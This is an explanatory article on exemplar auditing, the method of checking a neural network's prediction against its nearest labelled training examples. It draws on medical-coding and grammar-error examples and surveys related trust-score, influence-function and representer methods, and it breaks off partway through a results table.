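# Exemplar-based auditing: checking a neural prediction against its nearest labelled training examples

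## What it means to check a prediction against training examples

Exemplar auditing is a method for checking a neural network's predictions one at a time. A reviewer retrieves the training examples whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of the new case, then checks each one's correct label and whether the network predicted it. In *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, Schmaltz and Beam (2020) applied the method to hospital notes, building on a version Schmaltz had proposed a year earlier.

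When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician writes a discharge note, and a coder assigns it standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and procedures. One note in Schmaltz and Beam's appendix describes a man with a subdural hematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and the skull. The past medical history section includes the words "htn high cholesterol". A model predicts code 401.9, unspecified essential hypertension, and a reviewer has to accept or reject the prediction. This decision looks easy because "htn" is common shorthand for hypertension. But notes in this collection have 18 codes on average, and the evidence for many of those codes is weaker than a plain abbreviation.

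Suppose the model gives the code a confidence score of 0.80. If the score is calibrated, about 80% of predictions with scores near 0.80 are correct. Networks are often not well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the confidences of networks of its day did not match their accuracy, although *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some newer families that were both accurate and well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated score is an average over many cases, and the reviewer is checking only one. The score does not show which known cases this note resembles, or how the model did on them.

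Networks commonly use the softmax function to convert their raw outputs into probabilities over competing classes. Schmaltz (2025) explains in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* that a softmax probability reflects how far a case lies from the decision boundary, where the model would switch to another answer, but not how far it lies from the training data or whether the model was right about nearby training cases. This omission matters most for unfamiliar inputs. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, cite earlier findings that some classifiers give high confidence in regions where they had no training data.

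### Labels, scores and distances

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, called labels. A neural classifier learns to do this from examples whose labels are known. In a multi-class task, exactly one label applies to each input, as when a program sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. Medical coding is a multi-label task, because the same patient may have hypertension, a urinary infection and depression. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) treats medical coding as a separate yes-or-no decision for every code, and Schmaltz and Beam follow this set-up.

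For each code the network computes a raw score o, which may be any number, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(o) = 1 / (1 + e^(−o))

A raw score of 0 becomes 0.50, and a raw score of 1.4 becomes about 0.80. Schmaltz and Beam then assign a code when the result exceeds a threshold of 0.5. They suggest letting users adjust the threshold with a slider, since some will want fewer false alarms and others fewer omissions.

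The network computes long lists of intermediate numbers as it turns the words of the note into these scores. Each list is a vector, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Training adjusts the network until these numbers are good enough to separate notes that carry a code from notes that do not, so cases that the network handles alike tend to end up near each other. An audit stores the vectors of the training examples in an exemplar database, computes the vector of the new case (the query), and looks for the stored points closest to it.

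The usual measure of closeness is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry. Imagine a network whose vectors have only two numbers, with the query at (2, 3) and a training note A at (3, 4). The distance between them is

√((3 − 2)² + (4 − 3)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

If the other stored notes lie at (2, 1), (6, 3) and (5, 7), their distances from the query are 2, 4 and 5, so Note A is the nearest neighbour. Real vectors are much longer (6,200 numbers in the smaller of Schmaltz and Beam's two models), but the arithmetic is the same, with 6,200 squared differences under the root sign. A reviewer reads the text of the retrieved note rather than its coordinates. Distances are specific to this network, which may place notes that a physician would call alike far apart, or dissimilar notes close together.

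### Right and wrong predictions, and how to count them

Every training note comes with the labels that somebody recorded for it. After training, one can also run the model over the same notes and store its predictions. For any single label, a note then falls into one of four groups. It is a true positive if the model predicted the label and the record contains it, and a false positive if the model predicted it and the record does not. It is a false negative if the model missed a recorded label, and a true negative if the label appears in neither place. Here are the four invented notes again, sorted for code 401.9:

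| Training note | Vector | Distance from query | Model predicted 401.9 | Coders recorded 401.9 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 1.41 | yes | yes | true positive |
| B | (2, 1) | 2.00 | yes | no | false positive |
| C | (6, 3) | 4.00 | no | yes | false negative |
| D | (5, 7) | 5.00 | no | no | true negative |

Classical nearest-neighbour methods use only the recorded label of each stored case. Schmaltz treats the model's own prediction for each stored case as a further indicator of how reliable that case is. In the table, the closest note, A, supports accepting the code, but note B, for which the model wrongly proposed the same code, is only slightly further away. A reviewer who saw only A would miss B, so Schmaltz and Beam's procedure retrieves the nearest note of each of the four kinds.

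The same four groups give the standard measures of a classifier's accuracy. Suppose that a model has processed 100 notes, with these counts for code 401.9:

| | Recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 30 | 10 |
| Not predicted | 20 | 40 |

Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the recorded labels that the model found, here 30 out of 50, or 0.60. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.67, and it is low if either one is low.

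If an audit filter removes 8 of the 40 positive predictions, 6 wrong and 2 right, precision rises to 28 out of 32, or about 0.88, while recall falls to 28 out of 50, or 0.56. A filter that only removes positive predictions cannot raise recall, because it never finds a label that the model missed. Anyone who judges an audit by its precision therefore also needs to count the correct codes it removed.

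There are two ways to average a measure over thousands of labels. Micro-averaging pools the counts of all labels before dividing, so common codes dominate. Macro-averaging computes the measure for each label and takes the mean, so a code that occurs five times counts as much as one that occurs five thousand times. If the example also included a rare code that the model finds in 1 of the 10 notes that have it, micro-averaged recall would be 31 out of 60, or about 0.52, and macro-averaged recall would be the mean of 0.60 and 0.10, or 0.35. The gap can be far wider. Mullenbach and colleagues calculate that a system with perfect performance on the 500 most common codes, and none on the rest, would have a micro F1 of 0.842 and a macro F1 of 0.052. They also use precision at n, the fraction of the n highest-scored codes that are correct, because a coder who works with suggestions would look at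 a short list.

All these figures describe the model's performance on a particular set of test cases, and they apply to new cases only if those are of the same kind. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define test data as in-distribution when inputs X and labels Y have the same joint probability distribution in training and in use, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and as out-of-distribution otherwise. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a new hospital might write "high BP" where the old one wrote "htn". Under semantic shift, that relation itself changes, for instance because a category appears that was not in the training data. Both kinds of shift are common in intensive care. Zadorozhny and colleagues mention changes in the patient population and in treatment protocols, and COVID-19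 as a disease that no earlier training set could have covered.

An audit's search for the nearest neighbour always returns a training example, even if none is similar to the input. If a model trained on notes from 2010 receives a note about a COVID-19 patient, the search will still return the closest training note, perhaps one about influenza. The reviewer therefore needs to know how far that note is from the new one.

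### Hospital notes and billing codes

The hypertension note comes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The database covers 49,785 hospital admissions of 38,597 adult patients between 2001 and 2012, plus 7,870 newborns (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). It contains laboratory values, medications, vital signs and free text, with names and other identifying details removed. Researchers may use it for free after completing a course on research with human subjects and signing a data use agreement.

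The codes come from ICD-9-CM, the American adaptation of the ninth International Classification of Diseases. CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Ninth Revision, Clinical Modification (ICD-9-CM)* describes it as the official US system for coding hospital diagnoses and procedures. The US replaced it with ICD-10 on October 1, 2015. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, counted 13,000 diagnosis codes in the old system and 68,000 in the new one. In Mullenbach and colleagues' version of the data, human coders used 8,921 different codes, 6,918 for diagnoses and 2,003 for procedures. About 47,700 notes are for training and about 3,400 for the final test, and a smaller variant keeps only the 50 most frequent codes. The data are split by patient, so an audit of a test note cannot retrieve the same person's previous stay.

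According to *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), these two variants became the standard benchmark for automated coding. But they are a narrow sample, since the notes are all in English and reflect American coding practice no later than 2012 (*A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding*, 2022). A much larger successor, MIMIC-IV, now exists.

The correct answers here are billing codes. According to *diagnoses icd*, a page of MIT's documentation for the database, the hospital generates them for billing at the end of the stay, and even their order affects what it is paid. Their main advantage for research is that they already exist. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, estimated that having two coders go through all 52,726 notes again would take about 115 weeks and cost about $316,000. Schmaltz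 and Beam add that coarse labels like these are often the only ones medical researchers can readily get, and that a public dataset lets them compare their results with earlier work.

Because of how the codes are assigned, a "true positive" matches the record but not necessarily the patient's condition. Searle and colleagues explain that coders are not allowed to infer a condition that the text does not state. Even if a test result plainly indicates a disease, the coder must leave it out if no clinician has named it or if a clinician has called it only "possible". A recorded label therefore describes the paperwork more directly than the patient, and the paperwork contains errors. The codes are also not linked to particular words. The record for the man with the hematoma would list 401.9 for the whole stay without marking "htn", so a method that audits single words has to work out which word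 the code belongs to.

### Three questions for an audit

Schmaltz and Beam recommend their method for judging whether a prediction is reliable, understanding which features drive it, and finding discrepancies in the labels. These purposes raise different questions, and the same retrieved note can be good evidence on one but poor evidence on another.

To judge whether a prediction is likely to be right, an auditor only needs the retrieved notes to work as an indicator. The auditor can test this on notes the model has not seen by comparing how often predictions are correct when the nearest neighbour is a true positive and when it is not. This test does not require knowing how the network works.

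Resemblance to training examples is weaker evidence of why the model made a prediction than of whether the prediction is right. An ordinary trained network does not use the stored notes when it computes a score. The search is a separate step done afterwards. Suppose that one ward begins all its notes with the same heading, that most of its patients have hypertension, and that the model has come to rely on the heading. The nearest neighbours of a new note from that ward will mostly be true positives from the same ward, and the prediction will usually be right. A reviewer who sees "htn" in the query and in the retrieved notes could easily conclude, wrongly, that the abbreviation was the reason for the prediction.

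A reviewer who doubts the training data can use the model's predictions to search it for errors. If the nearest neighbour is a false positive whose text clearly mentions hypertension, either the model was wrong about that note or the coder forgot to enter the code. The reviewer can't use the stored label to decide which, because the label is what's in doubt, so someone has to go back and read the note.

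## Nearest neighbours as explanation and as a trust test, 1999 to 2019

Researchers were explaining neural networks with similar training cases about twenty years before Schmaltz and Beam's paper. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) wrote *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods* with medicine in mind, where it is important to understand what a complex model predicts. The stored cases that a nearest-neighbour classifier uses to make a decision can also serve as its explanation, but neural networks and decision trees do not look up stored cases. Caruana and colleagues therefore used the trained model to measure distance, and searched the training set for the cases most similar to the new one by that measure.

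For a neural network, finding the nearest training examples means comparing activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each input. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) credits Caruana and colleagues with pioneering this comparison, for a single-layer network. Activations can give quite different neighbours from the raw data. When patients are compared by their raw records, height may count as much as blood pressure. A network trained to predict hypertension will probably have learned to give height little weight, so two patients with similar blood pressure can have similar activations even if one is much taller.

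Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, continued this work with case-based reasoning, in which a program handles a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, report that merely showing the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and recommend choosing cases by how useful they are in an explanation. If a new patient has a systolic blood pressure of 165, the nearest training case may be a hypertensive patient at 166. But a hypertensive patient at 150 could be a better argument that the new patient is hypertensive, because the new patient's reading is higher.

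These early methods showed neighbours to a person. Three methods from 2018 also used neighbours to calculate how much to trust a prediction.

### Checking the labels of the neighbours

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors starts from a network that somebody has already trained in the ordinary way. A deep network computes one vector per layer, and Papernot and McDaniel look for neighbours at every layer, on the reasoning that a sound prediction should have support all the way through. Their procedure has five steps:

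1. Run all training examples through the network and store the vector from each layer.
2. Run the query through the network. At each layer, find the k training examples whose vectors point in the most similar direction (cosine similarity).
3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j) of the query x with the label j.
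4. Compute the same count for every case in a calibration set, labelled data kept out of training, using each case's true label.
5. Convert the query's count into a p-value, the share of calibration cases that had at least as many disagreeing neighbours:

p_j(x) = (number of calibration cases with nonconformity ≥ α(x, j)) / (number of calibration cases)

The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, and this p-value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

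In a hypothetical example, a four-layer network reads handwritten digits, with k = 75 per layer, so each query has 300 neighbours. For one query, 270 neighbours have the label "7", 25 have the label "1" and 5 have other labels. The nonconformity is 30 for "7" and 275 for "1". If 150 of 750 calibration cases have a nonconformity of 30 or more, the p-value for "7" is 0.20. If only 3 have 275 or more, the p-value for "1" is 0.004. The method predicts "7" with a confidence of 0.996 and a credibility of 0.20. No other label is plausible, but four out of five calibration cases had better support for their true label than this query has for "7". A credibility of 0.20 does not mean the prediction has a 20% chance of being right.

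Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with k = 75 on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed by Google Street View (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Accuracy barely changed. It was 99.1% instead of 99.2% on the digits, and slightly higher than the plain network's on the other two. They then gave two of the networks images unlike anything in the training data:

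| Network trained on | Test images | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Objects and animals | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower in every row, as it should be for unfamiliar images. But the two columns can't be compared directly, because on ordinary house numbers the softmax probability was nearly always above 0.8, while credibility took values across the whole range. The averages alone don't show how many familiar images a reviewer would reject with a cut-off that catches the unfamiliar ones.

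The method also helped with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. On the digits, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 94.4% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but reached only 16.8% against the Basic Iterative Method. Papernot and McDaniel then attacked their own method by altering an image so that its first-layer vector moved towards that of an image from another class. This attack succeeded on 19.6% of the digits and 70.0% of the house numbers, but the altered images often looked ambiguous or wrong to people too.

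Papernot and McDaniel also used the neighbours as explanations. A widely used image classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had presented this as a case of racial bias. The ten nearest training images of that class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. This suggested that the ball had contributed to the prediction, so Papernot and McDaniel tested the idea by cropping it out of the photograph. The prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours were all white tennis players, mostly on lawns.

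A second method, the Trust Score, is simpler. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, first clean the training data. Within each class, they measure how far each example is from its tenth-nearest neighbour and discard the fraction α with the largest distances, since these may be outliers. (This α has nothing to do with Papernot and McDaniel's.) For a query they then compute

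trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

where each distance runs to the closest example that survived the cleaning. Above 1, the query lies closer to the predicted class than to any other. Below 1, some other class is closer, which is a warning.

For the four invented notes from the previous section, the two classes are "has code 401.9" and "does not have code 401.9", and the model predicts the code. The nearest note with the code is A, at a distance of 1.41, and the nearest without it is B, at 2.00. The trust score is 2.00 / 1.41, or about 1.41. If the cleaning had removed B as an outlier, the nearest note without the code would be D, at 5.00, and the score would be about 3.5. Keeping or removing one doubtful training note can therefore determine whether a prediction looks safe.

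Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small public datasets with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. They ranked test cases by trust score and, separately, by the classifier's own confidence, then measured how often the classifier was right among the highest-ranked cases and wrong among the lowest-ranked. The trust score did consistently better, but its lead shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On four larger image collections it brought little or no improvement, and they call the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, "essentially a negative result". Hospital coding resembles the image collections more than the small datasets, because it has thousands of labels and vectors with thousands of numbers.

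The trust score's mathematical guarantee is also narrower than its name suggests. Under certain assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier is often wrong when two labels are almost equally likely. If coders enter 401.9 for only 55% of notes with a certain wording, predictions of 401.9 for those notes can have high trust scores and still be wrong 45% of the time.

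*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) later combined a case's neighbourhood and the classifier's output into a single trust estimate. In a test with logistic regression, the estimate for misclassified cases was generally lower than the classifier's own confidence, and the gap was largest for cases with many close neighbours.

Neither of the 2018 methods directly measures how far away the neighbours are. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors only counts their labels, so a strange query can have high credibility if its distant neighbours all agree. The trust score is a ratio of two distances, so it stays the same if both grow tenfold. Either method could therefore give a high score to a prediction on the COVID-19 note by a model trained on data from 2010.

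### Building the neighbours into the prediction

Card, Zhang and Smith (2018), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, changed the classifier itself. They removed the softmax from the end of an ordinary network and had the model compute each probability from the labels of the training examples, weighted by distance. If h is the vector of the query and h_i the vector of training example i, the probability of label k is

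P(y = k | x) = (sum of w(h, h_i) over training examples with label k) / (sum of w(h, h_i) over all training examples)

with weights that fall off quickly with distance:

w(h, h_i) = exp(−‖h − h_i‖²)

The squared distances for the four notes are 2, 4, 16 and 25. Note A has a weight of e^(−2), about 0.135, and note B has a weight of e^(−4), about 0.018. C and D have almost no weight. A has the code and B does not, so the probability of 401.9 is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.018), or about 0.88. A reviewer who looks at A and B has seen nearly everything that determined this probability, except why the network placed the notes where it did.

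Card and colleagues compared their classifier with a softmax network of the same size on nine datasets of tables, images and texts. For the texts, both used the kind of network that Mullenbach and colleagues had designed for medical codes. Their classifier's accuracy was within 0.003 of the softmax network's on eight datasets and lower on the ninth, at 0.760 compared with 0.774. It took about 50% longer to train per pass through the data.

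They also checked whether a short list of neighbours can stand in for the full sum. The single nearest training example gave the same label as the full model in 98% of cases when the task was to recognise subjective sentences, but in only 81% when it was to sort programming questions into 20 topics. Using the ten nearest raised the second figure to just 85%. So even when a model actually decides by its neighbours, the handful a reviewer sees can give a different label from the model's.

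The weights also measure how unfamiliar a query is. Suppose the squared distances to A and B were 102 and 104 instead of 2 and 4, with C and D even further away. The probability of 401.9 would still be 0.88, because it depends only on the ratio of the weights, but the weights would be practically zero. Card and colleagues therefore leave out the division and measure a label's support by the sum of its weights. They then convert this sum into a credibility using a calibration set, much as Papernot and McDaniel do with their counts.

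Card and colleagues ran their clearest test on a dataset of forest types, training on six of the seven types and testing on the seventh. Mean credibility for the unseen type was 0.9 when computed from the softmax network's predicted probability and 0.2 when computed from the new classifier's raw weights. The softmax network classified the unseen cases as extreme versions of a type in its training data. The gap was smaller when clothing classifiers were given images of digits, because both versions assigned low credibility to most of the images. Card and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help anyone, and left that for later work.

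### Resemblance and influence

The methods so far all retrieve training examples that resemble the query. Other methods, developed separately, identify the training examples that changed the prediction. The two sets of examples can differ, because a network's parameters depend on all its training data, including examples that look nothing like the query.

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and see what happens to the prediction. This is far too slow to do for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining, by a technique from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Let L be the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test case z_test is

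I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, which lists how the loss on z would change with each model parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it reflects how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. With n training examples, removing z changes the test loss by about −I/n. If I is negative, the loss would rise without z, so z is a helpful example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would become less confident in its prediction without the example.

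Koh and Liang checked the estimates on handwritten digits by removing influential examples one at a time, retraining each time, and comparing the actual change in loss with the estimate. The two matched closely for logistic regression. For a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. That is good agreement for a network that breaks the assumptions behind the formula, but the network is tiny by later standards.

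Their experiment with dog and fish images shows that a training image can strongly influence a prediction without resembling the test image. A large image network correctly recognised a fish, and some of the training images that helped it most were dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish. With a simpler classifier on the same task, influence fell as pixel distance from the test image increased, and distant training images had almost none.

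Koh and Liang showed how influence can help explain a model's errors, using a logistic regression trained on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They had deliberately removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, so that 3 of the 4 who remained were readmitted. The model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such error, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who were readmitted had pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth had pushed it the other way.

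Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, found a formula that contains both resemblance and influence. Let f_i and f_t be the last hidden vectors of training example i and test case t. If the training penalises large weights in the final layer, with a penalty of strength λ, and has fully settled, the model's raw score for the test case is exactly a sum over the training examples:

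raw score = Σ α_i (f_iᵀ f_t), where α_i = −(1 / 2λn) × (derivative of the loss on example i with respect to its raw score)

The product f_iᵀ f_t measures similarity, and α_i measures how much example i shaped the final layer. An example matters only if both are large. Yeh and colleagues call examples with a positive value excitatory because they raise the score, and those with a negative value inhibitory because they lower it. One of their networks mistook an antelope for a deer. The most inhibitory training images contained antelopes together with other animals but were labelled only as the other animal, so training on them had lowered the network's score for antelope.

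In their main test, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on images of cars and horses, which reduced test accuracy to 0.55. A simulated user then checked and corrected training labels in the order set by each method. Ordering by representer values uncovered as many wrong labels as ordering by influence functions, and its corrected data gave higher test accuracy. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, adds that representer points are more numerically stable than influence functions but depend only on the final layer, while influence functions depend on the whole model.

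For a yes-or-no label such as 401.9, with the usual loss, α_i is proportional to the recorded label (1 or 0) minus the probability the model assigns to the code. If coders recorded the code and the model assigns it 0.95, the difference is 0.05. If the model assigns it 0.10, the difference is 0.90, and the example has eighteen times the weight. The influence formula for logistic regression contains the same factor. A query's nearest neighbour can therefore be a typical note that the model fits easily and that had almost no influence on the prediction, while a note the model gets wrong may have had a great deal of influence.

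### What the neighbours left out

Influence functions and representer values therefore depend on how well the model handled each training example. But each combines this with other factors into a single number, from which a reviewer cannot tell whether the model missed the code on a training note or wrongly proposed it. The three neighbour-based methods omit this information because they use only the recorded labels. Note B, for example, lacks code 401.9 in the record, and it counts the same in all three methods whether the model wrongly predicted the code or correctly left it out.

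The neighbour-based methods also assume that each case has one correct class, and Card and colleagues list multi-label problems as future work. In medical coding, the model may have correctly predicted hypertension on the training note closest to a query, but missed a urinary infection and wrongly predicted depression. In 2019 a reviewer could have retrieved that note with any of these methods, but none of them would have shown which codes the model had got right and which it had got wrong.

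## Matching one word to its nearest training example, 2019

Schmaltz first used exemplar auditing on grammatical errors, a year before the work with Beam on hospital notes. In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019), Schmaltz trained networks to find the wrong words in sentences written by learners of English. Exemplar auditing also keeps the model's own prediction for every training word, which the 2018 methods did not. When the model flags a word in a new sentence, a reviewer can look up the most similar training word, read its sentence, and see whether the model flagged that word too. In the journal version (2021), Schmaltz tested stricter rules and a second task.

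Some of these networks learned only from labels for whole sentences, which showed that a sentence contained an error but not where. So Schmaltz had to divide the network's score for a sentence among its words before matching them.

### From a sentence score to word scores

The network starts with BERT, a large language model that other researchers had trained on 3.3 billion words. BERT gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, so "at" has different vectors in "at home" and "reply at your question". Schmaltz leaves BERT unchanged and adds a conventional word vector, for a total of 4,396 numbers per word.

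The next step is a small convolutional network with 1,000 filters. Each filter is a list of 4,396 weights. It multiplies a word's numbers by these weights and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get one value for that word. The value is high if the word fits a pattern the filter has learned. Max-pooling then keeps each filter's highest value in the sentence, or zero if all its values are negative. A linear layer multiplies each pooled value by a weight and adds up the results.

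This example applies an invented network with three filters to the sentence "I need informations". A positive score means the sentence contains an error.

| | I | need | informations | Pooled value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Filter 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Filter 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

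The contributions add up to 1.9, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of about 0.87. Each pooled value comes from one word. Filters 1 and 3 peak on "informations", so that word gets a score of 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4. Filter 2 peaks on "I", which gets −0.5. No filter peaks on "need", so it gets 0. The three word scores add up to the sentence score of 1.9, and the model flags "informations" because its score is above zero.

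Schmaltz calls this procedure BLADE, for "binary labeling via a convolutional decomposition". In general, the score of word n is

s_n = b + Σ W_m g_m, summed over the filters m that peak on word n

where g_m is the pooled value of filter m and W_m its weight. (Schmaltz's network has separate weights for "error" and "no error", and W_m is the difference between them.) The constant b is the bias of the linear layer. The sentence score includes it once, but Schmaltz adds it to every word, so with a bias the word scores no longer add up exactly. If b were −0.3 in the example, the sentence score would be 1.6, but the word scores would be −0.8, −0.3 and 2.1, which add up to 1.0.

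*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) found that max-pooling separates the important word sequences from the rest, which supports tracing the pooled values back to the text. It also found that one filter can respond to several kinds of phrase. A high value on a single filter therefore doesn't have a fixed meaning, so comparing words on all the filters together is safer.

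Filters can also cover several neighbouring words, and credit then goes to every word in the window. Schmaltz compared a BERT network with windows of three to five words and one with single-word filters. They were almost equally good at deciding whether a sentence contained an error, with F1 scores of 86.35 and 86.28. But only 26.76% of the words flagged by the wide filters were real errors, compared with 47.67% for the single-word filters. A high score on whole sentences therefore does not show that a model flags the right words.

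If word labels are available, Schmaltz can train the same word scores on them directly. If they are not, he can still use general knowledge about errors through a "min-max" version of the training. This pushes the lowest word score in every sentence below zero, since even a sentence with errors usually has some correct words. It pushes the highest score above zero if the sentence contains an error, and below zero if it does not.

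### The exemplar vector and the decision rule

A word's exemplar vector is the list of its values on all the filters. In the table, this is the column under the word, so the vector for "informations" is (2.0, −0.6, 0.5). The real vectors have 1,000 numbers. Exemplar vectors include the values that max-pooling discards, so the −0.6 affects the distance to other words although it did not affect the score.

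Schmaltz runs the trained model over the training sentences and stores, for each word, the exemplar vector, the sentence, the model's prediction, and any known labels. The grammar data has 28,700 training sentences. If they average about 15 words each, as in the test data, the exemplar database holds roughly 440,000 vectors. For each flagged word in a new sentence, the search returns the stored word whose vector is closest by Euclidean distance.

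Suppose that the database contains another "informations" at (1.8, −0.4, 0.6) and an "advices" at (1.4, 0.2, 0.5). Their distances from the query are

√(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.3 and √(0.6² + 0.8² + 0²) = 1.0

so the stored "informations" is the exemplar. The decision rule accepts the model's detection only if the model also flagged the exemplar. In the notation above, both word scores must be positive:

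s_query > 0 and s_exemplar > 0

This rule checks whether the model is consistent, not whether its prediction for the exemplar was correct. Two stricter versions also check the exemplar's true label. One requires that the exemplar's sentence contains an error, and the other requires that the exemplar word itself is an error, which is only possible if someone has labelled the individual words. All three versions use a single exemplar, whereas Schmaltz and Beam's later procedure retrieves four.

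The model can flag a word but not its nearest neighbour, because a word's score also depends on the other words in its sentence. For example, in the training sentence "I recieve informations", the misspelt "recieve" might have higher values than "informations" on filters 1 and 3. Both filters would then peak on "recieve", so "informations" would get a score of 0 and the model would not flag it, even if its exemplar vector were still (2.0, −0.6, 0.5). If this word were the exemplar for the query, the rule would reject a correct detection even though the distance was zero.

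The appendix of the journal version contains real matches. The exemplar for "informations" in "There are some informations you have asked me about" is the same word in "all the informations you need to know from me". The exemplar for "at" in "giving an answer at this question" comes from "I'm going to reply at your question", where the learner made the same mistake with a different verb.

Exemplars also depend on how the model was trained. Two of the models missed the error in "It isn't easy giving an answer", where "giving" should be "to give". For the min-max model, trained on sentence labels, the nearest training word to "giving" was "describing" in "It's very difficult describing all emotion I felt", which has the same construction. For the model trained on word labels, it was "giving" in "To say nothing about his or her giving advice!", which has a different construction. A reviewer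 might find the first match useful and the second puzzling.

### Effects on precision and recall

Schmaltz tested the rule on 2,700 sentences from the First Certificate in English (FCE) data, a standard collection for this task. About 15% of the words in the test set are errors. The usual measure is F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, on the assumption that users of grammar checkers dislike false alarms more than omissions:

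F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

All figures are percentages:

| Labels used in training | Rule applied | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | no | 75.00 | 31.40 | 58.70 |
| Words | yes | 85.14 | 22.00 | 54.09 |
| Sentences | no | 47.67 | 36.70 | 44.98 |
| Sentences | yes | 56.36 | 26.92 | 46.24 |
| Sentences, with min-max | no | 54.87 | 29.10 | 46.62 |
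| Sentences, with min-max | yes | 63.79 | 20.03 | 44.39 |

Precision rose by about nine or ten points for all three models. Recall fell by about as much, and F0.5 improved for only one. That improvement is small, since Schmaltz regards a two-point difference between such models as noise.

These percentages imply that for every 1,000 real errors, the model trained on word labels flagged about 419 words, 314 of them correctly. After the rule, about 258 flags were left, 220 of them correct. The rule removed about 160 flags, of which about 94, or 59%, were correct. For the model trained on sentence labels without min-max, the same calculation gives about 33%. In both cases the rejected detections were less reliable than the accepted ones, so the exemplar does carry information. But most of the better model's rejected detections were still correct. The rule is therefore better suited to choosing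 which predictions a person should check than to deleting them, and Schmaltz recommends in the journal version that rejected predictions go to a human.

A simpler way to raise precision is to flag fewer words by raising the threshold. Schmaltz did this for the model trained on sentence labels, using 1,000 sentences with word labels to choose the threshold. Precision was 63.89 and recall 23.27, for an F0.5 of 47.36. The exemplar rule had lower precision, at 56.36, and slightly higher recall, at 26.92. So on familiar text the rule had no clear advantage in accuracy over a well-chosen threshold, but it needs no word labels and gives the reviewer a training sentence to read.

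Requiring that the exemplar's sentence contain an error made almost no difference here. In the journal version, precision with this requirement was 85.17 for the model trained on word labels and 56.79 for the one trained on sentence labels.

### Updating a model through its database

The same requirement mattered much more on unfamiliar text. A grammar checker trained on students' sentences may also have to process professional writing, where it should flag very little. To simulate this, Schmaltz added 2,000 correct sentences from news articles to the FCE test set. The min-max model's recall stayed at 29.10 because the added sentences contained no errors, but its false alarms more than tripled, which lowered its precision from 54.87 to 25.04.

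Schmaltz then put another 50,000 news sentences into the exemplar database, all labelled as correct. The model did not train on them. It only processed them once, to compute their vectors and predictions. The results for the min-max model on the mixed test set were:

| Sentences in database | Exemplar must be | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | – | 25.04 | 29.10 | 25.76 |
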